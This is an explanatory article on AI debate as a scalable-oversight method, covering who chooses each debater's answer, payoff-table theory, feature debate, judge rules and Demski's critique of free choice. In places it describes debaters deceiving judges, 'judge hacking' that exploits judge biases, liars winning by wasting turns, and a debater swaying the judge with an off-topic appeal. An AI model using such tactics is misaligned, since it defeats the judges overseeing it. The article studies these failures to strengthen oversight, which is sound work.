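# Assigned answers and separate answering in AI debate

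## What is AI debate, and who decides which answer each side defends?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which of them has the right answer. The debaters earn reward by winning. The people running the debate can use the verdict to answer the question or to train the systems to give answers that stand up to an opponent's arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is now one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

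Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. If they can't, training produces a model that merely sounds truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) pointed out. Debate helps the rater by adding a second system, about as capable as the first, that gains by pointing out what is wrong with the first system's output.

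### Why a dispute can be easier to judge than an answer

A novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion-level program has just played a good move. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two copies play on to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score. Irving and colleagues modeled AI debate on this. Whether the move is good depends on a tree of possible continuations that is far too big to show anyone, and a single game follows one path through it. Each player would have left that path if it had found a better one, so the path is evidence about the rest of the tree, provided the players are strong.

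Arguments can work in a similar way. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. The jurors could not have done the analysis themselves, but they may be able to tell which expert has the stronger argument, especially if the experts keep narrowing their disagreement until it depends on something simple.

In one of the paper's examples, the narrowing is exact. The question is how many prime numbers there are below some huge number. Alice, one of the debaters, gives a total that no judge could verify by counting. She must also say how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob picks again, until one number is left,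 which the judge tests for primality. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, this takes about a hundred halvings, and the judge does only some addition and subtraction and one primality test. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no winning reply.

This is an instance of a general theorem. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge checks proposed answers directly, it can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach the PSPACE limit.

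For ordinary arguments, such as those about immigration policy, Irving and colleagues assumed that a debater will have more trouble keeping up a lie than its opponent will have refuting it. They called this their central claim. It may hold because a lie has to fit with everything around it, and the opponent can choose which detail to examine. In one of their illustrations, two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that the middle of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims that the animal is a dog, so he has to explain the green spot another way, and he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle as well.

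The authors hoped that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own). They acknowledged that whether this condition holds depends on the setting and can only be determined by experiment. A judge may cling to a falsehood she already believed, or a sound refutation may rely on concepts she cannot follow. Debaters trained to win may also learn to exploit a judge's biases, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls "judge hacking".

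### The game, step by step

The basic game has five parts.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

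The judge also needs a rule for picking the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest simply favouring the debater who said the most useful true thing.

Their running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which had not occurred to the judge, and now Alaska looks like the answer. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge can't tell when to stop from how certain she feels, because she might have been sure of Bali before she heard about the passport, and sure of Alaska before she heard about the expedited service.

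A debate follows one line of attack and defence rather than surveying the subject, so it leaves out a lot, such as Bali's beaches and the pleasant Alaskan summer. The debaters must also stick to their answers. If Alice dropped Alaska halfway through and said Hawaii was the best choice, she should lose, even if Hawaii is lovely, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer.

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters through self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system improves by playing against itself. One model can play both Alice and Bob, which keeps the two sides evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger, she could get away with lies that Bob could not refute. Each side also faces a tougher opponent as it improves.

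A recent example comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model in two roles: as Alice it writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticises one. A weaker model, which training leaves unchanged, judges each exchange eight times. Alice's reward r is the share of those votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. (The rewards add up to one and not to zero, but the incentives are the same.)

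Irving and colleagues note that after training, a system can skip the arguing and stop at step 2, where it states its answer. Steps 3 to 5 exist to make that answer good, so it matters a good deal who controls step 2.

### Picking an answer and arguing for it

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call the two halves of the game the answering phase and the argumentation phase. The answer each side will defend is settled in the first phase, and the sides argue for those answers in the second. This division helps with the theory because a debater who can foresee how each argument would end can treat the choice of answer as a separate game. It is also useful in practice because finding a defensible answer and defending it are different skills, and the same system need not do both.

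The original proposal is a free-choice debate, in which both debaters pick their own answers. Irving and colleagues counted this as a safety advantage because no one has to lie, and both sides may argue for the same answer. Lawyers and competitive debaters, by contrast, often have to defend a position someone else chose. In Kovařík and Carey's basic model the debaters choose simultaneously, but they also allow a version where one debater sees the other's answer before choosing. The holiday example reads most naturally as one where the debaters choose in turn, and Bob names Bali because he has heard Alice say Alaska.

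In their experiments, however, the same authors assigned the roles instead of letting the debaters choose, making one debater honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest side beats any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and a debater trained to win would end up honest. They had a further reason with human debaters, who might both tell the truth out of habit if left to choose, giving the judge no lies to detect. This is an assigned debate, in which the designer fixes the answer each debater must defend.

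Much of the later experimental work follows the same pattern. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned one human debater the right answer to a question about a short story and another debater a wrong answer. The judge had not read the story. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so a debater assigned the wrong answer still had an incentive to argue it well. Carro and colleagues assigned true and false statements to two copies of an AI model. They also required each copy to keep to reasoning that fitted its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

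Assigning each debater an answer makes for a clean test of the judge, but it does not by itself teach a system which answer to give, because neither debater chose the answer it defends.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) introduced open debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for questions with two possible answers. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would choose, and the other, the antagonist, is assigned the opposite one. The researchers considered this closer to how developers would use debate in training. The antagonist still has to defend a false answer whenever the protagonist is right.

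Proposer-critic debate removes that obligation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a version in which a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree. Neither can switch sides once the arguing starts. The judge then rules only on the proposer's solution. A critic who agrees with a correct solution can win alongside the proposer, and both can lose together, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

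Debaters called "critics" can have different incentives. Bob, in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, is also a critic, and one version of his instructions tells him to confirm correct solutions. Yet his reward is always 1 − r, like an antagonist's, so he gains only when the judge turns against Alice. Theoretical work often sets up debate in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, one AI answers the question, another disputes whether the answer is correct, and the game between them is zero-sum.

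A designer can also separate answering from debating completely. One system answers the question, and two others debate whether its answer is right or whether a rival answer is better. The designer can use the result to check an answer of doubtful origin, or to train the answering system by reinforcing answers that win the debate. Researchers have tried this training method on small image-recognition tasks.

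| Design | Who picks the answers | Who argues | Who earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, simultaneous | Each debater, without seeing the other's choice | Both debaters | The winner, at the loser's expense |
| Free choice, in turn | One debater, then the other after seeing the first answer | Both debaters | The winner, at the loser's expense |
| Assigned | The designer, typically one true answer and one false | Both debaters, each for the answer it received | The debater who persuades the judge, whether or not its answer is true |
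| Open | The protagonist; the antagonist gets the opposite answer | Both debaters | The winner, at the loser's expense |
| Proposer-critic | The proposer; the critic chooses whether to agree | Proposer and critic, sometimes on the same side | Each side whose position matches the verdict, so both can win or lose |
| Separate answerer with hired debaters | A system that takes no part in the arguing | Two other systems | The debater that wins; in training, also the answerer if its answer survives |

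The last column describes the rules of each game, but in many experiments the rewards don't change the models. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study and in Carro and colleagues' study, the researchers prompted models to debate and did not train them on the verdicts.

### One AI and a judge

To find out what the second debater adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues to the judge for one of two answers. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant's answer is assigned at random, with a 50% chance of each, and the judge can question the consultant before deciding. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge sees the same amount of argument per round as in debate.

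Consultancy was meant as a worst case of RLHF. A model that has learned to please its raters may mislead them some of the time, but a consultant is assigned the wrong answer in half of all sessions and then tries to mislead the judge from the start.

That makes consultancy a rather easy baseline to beat. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes a stronger baseline of the same name, in which the AI picks the answer it argues for. During training, it chooses a side and writes a justification, and its reward is the probability the judge then gives to that side. For a new question, the side it picks is the final answer. Roger argues that this can work even with an AI that would prefer to deceive, because if the truth is easier to argue for, an AI trained to be convincing has to pick the truth. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and one critic replied that a judge who hears only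 one side may find a true case and a false one equally plausible.

A researcher involved in the earlier experiments defended the coin flip in another reply to Roger. Suppose a consultant that chooses its own side is right 90% of the time. A judge can then score 90% by agreeing with everything it says, which makes it hard to tell what the supervision method contributed. The coin flip avoids this problem by starting from 50/50. The same researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its side. The model would defend the answer it expected the judge to find most convincing against the next most convincing one, and the verdict would feed back into how it chooses.

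### Discussion among models

Some research uses the name "multi-agent debate" for a different procedure, which aims to improve the models' own answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a language model answer a question separately, then read one another's responses and revise their own over several rounds to reach a common answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examines a version in which a majority vote among the models decides the final answer. Neither version has a weaker judge to persuade or penalizes a model for changing its answer.

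## Which answer wins in theory when debaters choose, and when answers are fixed for them?

Kovařík and Carey's theory of debate assumes idealised debaters who can foresee every argument and reply, and so know in advance how a dispute between any two answers would end. This assumption reduces a debate to a table of numbers, which we can use to work out which answer wins when the debaters choose their own answers and which wins when a designer assigns them.

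### From arguments to a table of payoffs

The model starts with a world, meaning a full description of the relevant facts, drawn at random from a known probability distribution. Both debaters see it in full, pick their answers simultaneously and then argue. At the end, the judge may run one check on the facts, and the debaters receive payoffs between −1 and 1 that add up to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome of the debate, and a coin flip breaks ties. The debate error is the distance between that outcome and the truth. The judge applies a fixed rule that both debaters know, and is not a player in the game.

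Once both answers are fixed, the rest of the debate is a game like chess, in which the players take turns and see every move. Such a game has a value, which is the payoff a player can expect in any Nash equilibrium. Each pair of answers therefore has a value v(a, b), the payoff to a debater who defends answer a against an opponent who defends b when both argue as well as possible. If a coin decides who argues first and the rules treat the debaters alike, then v(b, a) = −v(a, b), so two debaters who defend the same answer get 0 each.

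A debater who knows these numbers can choose an answer without thinking about the arguments. The answering phase is then a symmetric zero-sum matrix game, like rock-paper-scissors. Each side names an answer, and the table gives the payoffs. An assigned debate uses the same table, but the designer picks both answers.

### What it means for truth to win

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if, in every world that could occur, every equilibrium leads to an outcome with zero error. In their looser versions, a debate is ε-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds ε, and ε-truth-promoting in expectation if the average error is at most ε.

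Later papers keep this idea but differ in the details. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* counts as a success if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on each question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument requires that both debaters are honest in equilibrium and that debaters with realistic computing power can reach that equilibrium in training.

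Two further measures help compare free choice with assignment. The truth-win probability applies to assigned debates and is the chance that the true answer at least ties against a false answer picked at random. The truth-promotion likelihood is the chance that an optimal debater picks the true answer when free to choose. If the table has more than one equilibrium, this second measure uses one picked at random. The two numbers can differ greatly.

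### One strong falsehood is enough

Suppose a question has one true answer, T, and two false answers, F1 and F2. T beats F1 by 0.8, F2 beats T by 0.2, and F2 beats F1 by 0.6. Each row below gives a debater's payoffs for defending that row's answer.

| | Opponent defends T | Opponent defends F1 | Opponent defends F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defend T** | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| **Defend F1** | −0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
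| **Defend F2** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

F1 does worse than F2 against every possible opponent, so a debater who is free to choose never picks it. Once F1 is ruled out, F2 does better than T whichever remaining answer the opponent gives. Both debaters therefore choose F2, so the judge hears the same false answer from both sides and the truth-promotion likelihood is 0. T's largest win, 0.8 against F1, makes no difference because neither debater defends F1.

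Now suppose the designer assigns T to one debater and gives the other F1 or F2 at random. T wins against F1 and loses to F2, so the truth-win probability is one half. But a debater who always defends T gets an average payoff of (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3 per debate, so the assigned debates reward the truth on average.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose there are 100 false answers. T beats 99 of them, and the remaining one beats T and the other 99. The truth-win probability is then 99%, but two debaters who choose their own answers will both pick the false answer that beats all the others. An experimenter who ran 50 assigned debates, each against a random false answer, would have about a 60% chance of never drawing that answer.

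In general, both debaters saying T is an equilibrium only if no false answer beats T. If T beats every false answer outright, there is no other equilibrium, since a debater who sometimes gave a false answer would lose on average to one who always said T. Free choice therefore tests T against the strongest false answer, while assigning the opponent a random false answer tests it against a typical one. A designer could make the assigned test just as hard by always giving the opponent the false answer that does best against T, but she would have to know which one that is, and on a hard question the debaters are better placed to find it.

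The equilibrium also depends on how the false answers do against each other. If one entry in the example is reversed, so that F1 beats F2 by 0.6, then T beats F1, F1 beats F2, and F2 beats T, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the only equilibrium, each debater picks T with probability 37.5%, F1 with 12.5% and F2 with 50%. The truth-promotion likelihood rises from 0 to 0.375, although T does as well against each false answer as before and the truth-win probability is still one half. Even 0.375 overstates how often the truth wins the debate, because a debater who picks T can still lose to one who picks F2. T is the outcome only about 23% of the time.

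With a cycle like this, it also matters whether the debaters choose at the same time. If one chooses first and the other sees the choice, the second can always pick the answer that beats it. The first debater therefore says T, which keeps its loss smallest, at 0.2 against an opponent who says F2. In the original table, F2 beats everything, so both debaters say F2 whether they choose together or in turn.

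### Questions with two possible answers

If a question has only one true answer T and one false answer F, the table reduces to one number, v(T, F). When it is positive, meaning T is easier to argue for than F, free choosers both say T, and a debater assigned T beats one assigned F. When it is negative, free choosers both say F, and the debater assigned F wins. In this model, an assigned debate on a yes-or-no question therefore shows which answer debaters would choose freely.

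In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) reached a similar condition from a different model. The debaters know the answer and the human doesn't. They commit to answers one after another, and then each presents one piece of evidence per round for its own answer. If they all give the same answer, the human has to accept that answer without a debate. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the human's score for a false answer and 1 + λ to her score for the true one, so λ measures how much easier the truth is to support. A debater gains 1 if the human selects it, plus a small amount ε if she ends up with the right answer. If ε is negative, the debater slightly prefers her to be wrong.

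With two debaters, both give the true answer when λ is positive and the false answer when λ is negative, whatever the sign of ε. Competition for the human's approval outweighs what the debaters would otherwise like her to believe, and which answer competition favours depends on the evidence.

Adding a third debater changes the result, because two pieces of evidence per round outweigh one, whichever side is right. The answer with more debaters behind it therefore wins, and a small λ no longer matters. If ε is negative and the first debater tells the truth, the second does best to give the false answer, because the third will join it and each debater gets more when two share the reward than when three do. The first debater foresees this and gives the false answer too. Sornwanee proves that the pattern holds for any odd number of debaters, provided that λ and ε are small and the debate is long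 enough to overcome the human's initial opinion. If ε is positive, an odd number of debaters all tell the truth, even when the truth is the harder answer to support. The equivalence between free choice and assignment on yes-or-no questions therefore depends on there being two debaters.

A short list of answers also keeps out replies unrelated to the question. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* gives the example of a judge who asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice says 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues that rewarding his reply would be best for the world. If the judge cares about consequences, a capable enough Bob may persuade her. One reader objected that the judge could mark 4 as the right answer and still act on Bob's advice. Free-form answers add a vast number of rows to the payoff table, and any one of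 them might beat the truth. Restricting debaters to yes or no, or to multiple choice, would remove the problem in practice, though in principle a judge could still vote for the wrong option because of its consequences. The restriction would also stop debaters from pointing out a misunderstanding in the question, which is sometimes the only safe reply.

### Feature debate

So far the payoffs have been made-up numbers. To see where they might come from, Kovařík and Carey devised feature debate, a toy version of debate in which we can calculate them.

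A world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function of these features, also between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no questions fit this format if 1 means yes and 0 means no, and the numbers in between can serve as probabilities. The debaters take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the different worlds, updates them correctly on each feature she learns, and ends with an estimate of the function's value. Each debater's payoff is the distance between its opponent's answer and this estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and the estimate. If the estimate is 0.4 and the debaters' answers are 0.5 and 0.9, the distances are 0.1 and 0.5, so the first debater gets 0.4 and the second gets −0.4.

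The debater with the higher answer wants to push the judge's estimate up, and the other wants to push it down. Whoever argues second has an advantage, because they can respond to what the first debater has revealed. With best play, the judge's estimate therefore ends at a low value, L, if the debater pushing down argues second, and at a high value, H, if the debater pushing up does. In some debates, L and H are equal.

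Kovařík and Carey's Lemma 8 is that the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval from L to H. A coin decides who argues second, so a debater can expect to be judged against L half the time and against H half the time. Any answer inside the interval has the same average distance from the two points, (H − L)/2. An answer outside it adds its own distance from the interval to that average. The expected payoff is therefore the opponent's distance from the interval minus one's own:

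v(a, b) = (distance of b from the interval) − (distance of a from the interval).

The worst possible debate error is the distance from the truth to whichever end of the interval is further away.

Feature debate can't produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because each answer has a single score, its distance from the interval, and the closer answer always wins. The margins also add, so if F2 beats T by 0.2 and T beats F1 by 0.8, F2 must beat F1 by 1. The table with T, F1 and F2 could not have come from a feature debate, and real arguments may not follow these rules either.

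### How long a debate has to be

In one example, the answer to a question is 1 if four yes/no features all hold, and 0 otherwise. All four do hold, so the true answer is 1. The judge initially gives each feature an independent 1/2 chance of holding, and so a 1/16 chance that all four hold. Each debater may reveal two features.

A debater who wants a high estimate reveals two of the four relevant features. The judge learns that both hold, and her estimate rises to 1/4. A debater who wants a low estimate cannot lower it, because revealing any relevant feature would raise it further, so it talks about irrelevant ones. The order makes no difference, and L and H are both 1/4.

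Debaters who choose their own answers both pick 1/4, the judge's estimate. If one of them gave the true answer, 1, instead, it would lose by 0.75. If the designer assigns 1 to one debater and 0 to the other, the true answer is 0.75 away from the judge's estimate and the false one is 0.25 away, so the debater defending the truth loses by 0.5. That debater would lose to an opponent assigned any other answer between 0 and 1, because 1 is the furthest from 1/4.

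Free choice does slightly better here, with an error of 0.75 compared to 1 for the assigned debate, but only because the debaters can answer with a fraction. If they had to choose between 0 and 1, both would say 0.

The result changes if each side may reveal more features.

| Features each side may reveal | Judge's final estimate, and the answer free choosers give | Payoff for defending 1 against 0 |
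|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

With four reveals, the honest debater can show the judge every feature the answer depends on, whatever its opponent does. Debaters who choose their own answers both say 1, and a debater assigned the true answer wins by the largest possible margin. This illustrates Proposition 9, under which a feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more features than each side can reveal.

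The guarantee fails if the debate is even one step too short. According to Proposition 10, if the answer depends on N + 1 features and each side can reveal only N, the error can reach 1 in the worst world and can average 1/2 over all worlds. For the worst case, Kovařík and Carey use a similar all-or-nothing question, except that each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 and must equal exactly 1. The judge considers this so unlikely that her estimate stays at 0 until she has seen every feature.

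In the average-case example, the question is whether the number of features that hold is odd or even. If each feature is equally likely to hold or not, knowing all but one tells the judge nothing about the answer, because the last can still flip it. Neither debater can reveal all the features alone, and either can refuse to help. Debaters who choose their own answers therefore both say 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2 because the true answer is 0 or 1. If one debater were assigned the true answer and the other the false one, they would tie.

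A dishonest debater can also win by wasting the honest debater's turns. Suppose the answer is 0 if a certain rare problem is present, unless an equally rare fix is present too. The judge initially expects neither, so they don't affect her estimate, but both are in fact present. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the fix. A question with many such pairs may use up all the honest debater's turns, and they run out sooner if each problem takes several reveals to explain away.

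Debate works better on some questions. Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each debater then presents the strongest evidence for its side, and the order of arguing stops mattering. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, three independent facts each double the odds, and one fact cuts them to a quarter. Together, these facts make the odds 2 to 1 in favour, a probability of 2/3. If each side may present one fact, the judge ends at 1/3. With up to two facts each she ends at 1/2, and with up to three she reaches 2/3. A short debate favours the side with one strong argument over the side with several weak ones, but the error shrinks as the debate gets longer, and it depends on how much evidence each side has left. If the debaters present their strongest facts first, the judge can also bound the strength of the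 remaining evidence and stop once the losing side can no longer catch up.

### The last word as a warning sign

People running a real debate don't know the true answer, so they can't measure the error directly, but they can check how much the payoffs depend on who argues second. If both answers lie between L and H, the debater who argues second wins by exactly the difference between the two answers, which can be as large as the width of the interval. The worst error is at least half that width, and equals half only when the truth lies exactly in the middle. So if swapping the order of the debaters changes their payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

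The odd-or-even question is an extreme example. Suppose the judge thinks each feature is very unlikely to hold, but they all do. Each time she learns that another one holds, she becomes almost certain that it is the last. Her estimate then swings from nearly 0 to nearly 1 or back, so whoever speaks last decides where it ends up.

A large last-mover advantage is a reason for distrust, but its absence doesn't show that the truth is winning. In the debate about four features with two reveals each, L and H are the same, so it makes no difference who argues second, yet the error is still 0.75.

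### How much depends on the judge

Kovařík and Carey's judge has accurate prior probabilities and updates correctly on each fact, but she treats the facts as if they had reached her by chance, ignoring that the debaters picked them. Sornwanee's human also ignores this selection.

This has a large effect on the four-feature example. If even one of the four features had failed to hold, the debater defending 0 could have won at once by revealing it. The only good explanation for that debater spending both its turns on irrelevant features is that all four hold, so the answer is 1. A judge who reasoned this way would need far fewer reveals. The Go analogy in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on the same kind of inference.

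The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers people who try to influence a decision-maker by giving her information she can verify. If she is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and what they want, she may learn everything relevant even if they don't compete. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed. In the four-feature debate, the two sides' interests are completely opposed, but the true answer still loses because the limit on reveals keeps half the relevant facts from a judge who draws no conclusions from what the debaters leave out.

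A designer can also choose the judge's rule with the debaters' incentives in mind. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2016) treats a debate as a way to get information from two informed people who hold opposing positions, and looks for the rules most likely to lead the listener to the right conclusion. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) takes a similar approach to debates with fixed sides. The judge announces in advance how she will pick the winner, and the debaters respond to that rule.

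In their example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went along with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must supply four supporting cases, which the politician can check. One side has 32 cases to choose from and the other has 8, but she doesn't know which. Both can easily find four, so she can't tell from four cases alone which side has more. Heckett and Conitzer suggest that she announce an arbitrary preference, such as for cases from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the side with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

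A more systematic version of the rule ranks all possible sets of four cases at random and favours the economist who offers the higher-ranked set. The stronger side can form 35,960 sets and the weaker side only 70, so the weaker side wins about once in 500 debates. Under this rule, the judge's error falls roughly in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options. If the economists know each other's options, other rules can make it fall much faster. Even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete.

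The payoffs in an assigned debate therefore depend on the judge's rule as well as on the facts. In the economists' debate, a judge who just follows her impressions might declare a draw, while one with a well-chosen rule would almost always decide correctly. But Heckett and Conitzer's results hold only if the right side has more arguments. If true but misleading evidence gives the wrong side more arguments, the same rule would favour that side.

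### Lies, larger claims and imperfect debaters

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters in a feature debate never lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it and punish the liar. Their results depend heavily on this assumption. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a zero-sum debate in which debaters can say anything without penalty, and proves that the judge can end up no more accurate than if she had heard no debate. The result resembles what economists call a babbling equilibrium. If the judge ignores the debaters, they have no reason to say anything informative, and if they say nothing informative, she is right to ignore them. In feature debate, the judge's ability to check at least one claim rules this out.

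In another respect, the toy model makes debate look weaker than it is. Its debaters can only reveal single facts, whereas real ones can make larger claims and have to defend them. In the prime-counting game described by Irving and colleagues, Alice's subtotals let Bob find her mistake in about a hundred steps. If the debaters could only reveal whether individual numbers were prime, Proposition 9 would guarantee a true outcome only if each of them could go through the entire range. The debate over the four-feature question would also be much shorter if the debater defending 0 had to name a feature that fails. The other debater would then reveal that the named feature holds, and the debate would end. Kovařík and Carey regard such commitments as critical to the success of debate, but left modelling them to later work.

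They also assume that both debaters play optimally. With weaker players, the better debater may win with the worse answer, and a losing debater may complicate the argument, as Go players do when behind, hoping for a chance to recover. In an assigned debate, the debaters can swap sides to even out differences in skill. With free choice, a debater may also fail to find the answer that would have won. If that answer is F2, the failure helps the true answer, and the debate may seem to promote truth until the debaters get better at searching. An equilibrium in the table also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, and free choice makes reaching it harder because debaters who give the same answer have nothing to argue about.

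## What goes wrong when debaters choose their own answers?

In theory, debaters who choose their own answers settle on whichever is easiest to defend. The judge's verdicts are the only training signal that can lead them to it. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) argued that free choice can make those verdicts less useful as the debaters get better. The alignment researchers Rohin Shah, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano proposed fixes in reply, and Demski accepted some of them.

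### When one debater answers first

Suppose Alice names her answer before Bob does, and the true answer is also the easiest to defend. After enough training, Alice gives the true answer. Irving and colleagues would let Bob repeat it, but then the two have nothing to debate. Demski had assumed that ties would go to Alice, so that Bob would have a reason to disagree. Under that rule, Bob can only look for a plausible lie, because Alice has already taken the best answer.

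Suppose Alice is right 95% of the time, and a judge who has seen many such debates knows this before anyone argues. Bob then exposes a mistake in her argument of a kind that is three times as likely when her answer is wrong as when it is right. A judge who began at even odds would now be 75% confident in Bob. But this judge began at 19 to 1 in Alice's favor and still gives her an 86% chance of being right, so she wins. She would also have won without the mistake, so the verdict gives her no reason to avoid repeating it.

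Demski illustrated this with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. The debaters are supposed to narrow the dispute with subtotals, as in the prime-counting game. Alice says the sum is 92 and offers no support. Bob says it is 91, with 50 in one half of the list and 41 in the other. Alice calls him a liar without saying where the lie is. Bob's subtotals have only given her more to attack. The judge has no time to add up the list and knows that Alice is usually the honest one, so she wins without having to locate the lie, whether or not the sum is 92.

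A more suspicious judge does no better. If she trusts neither debater, she has only unverified subtotals and a few sums she can check, which aren't enough to determine the answer. Early in training she would be right to be suspicious, because both debaters say many false things. But if she is suspicious, a debater gains little by learning to give subtotals. Demski accepted that a moderately trusting judge might work, but he wanted to see the argument for it.

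Irving and colleagues had worried about a similar failure in the debaters. Once both have learned to be honest, they no longer meet lies and forget how to expose them, so whichever debater starts lying again wins. In Demski's version, the debaters may still know how to expose a lie, but the judge has stopped listening. Irving and colleagues suggested sometimes training against opponents saved from earlier stages. That might help with Demski's problem too, since a judge who sometimes meets an older, less reliable Alice can't assume she is telling the truth.

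A model that has to choose between answers can learn the same shortcut. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a training method in which a model reads two earlier responses to a question and then gives a final answer. The most common response is usually the most likely to be right, so the paper warns that always showing it first could teach the model to pick by position instead of examining the reasoning.

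### When both answer at once

If Alice and Bob answer simultaneously, as in Kovařík and Carey's basic model, the judge can't use the order of their answers as a clue. But in self-play they are usually copies of the same network given the same question, so they are likely to give the same answer. Late in training, they may agree because the network has found the best answer, but early on they can agree just as easily on a bad one, and then there is no debate to reveal its flaws. Adding random noise to each copy may not help for long, because the noise is unrelated to the question and the network may learn to ignore it.

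A designer could require the two answers to differ. Demski objected that any rule treating both debaters alike must push both away from the best answer, so both are probably wrong. For example, if the question asks for a sum and the correct answer is 91, they might say 90 and 92. The objection is a little too strong, because a coin flip could decide which debater keeps its preferred answer, and then one of them still says 91. But that debater chose first, and if the judge can tell which debater did, the original problem returns.

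### Repairs and what they cost

Shah's simplest suggestion was to draw again whenever the answers match, which a person or another model can check. He added that training is probably finished if almost every pair matches. Demski replied that agreement between two copies of one network is weak evidence that the answer is good. If the designer moves on to a new question after each match, the network gets no feedback on the questions where its answers match, including those it consistently gets wrong.

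Redrawing answers to the same question avoids this, but it can take many draws. A network that gives one answer 99% of the time needs about 50 pairs to produce two different answers, and at 99.9% it needs about 500. Most of the less common answers will also be worse than the usual one. Even when the right answer turns up, the network may not yet be able to defend it, in which case it loses and gives that answer even less often.

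Shah also proposed importance sampling, in which the designer forces the two answers to differ, then weights the result by how likely that pair was to come up naturally. This requires knowing how probable any given answer was, which is harder when the same answer can be worded in many ways. If Alice gives an answer that the network produces 99% of the time and the designer makes Bob choose something else, a full correction counts that debate at a hundredth of the usual weight. The designer avoids repeatedly redrawing answers, but rare disagreements still have little influence. Demski nevertheless agreed that some version of this would probably work.

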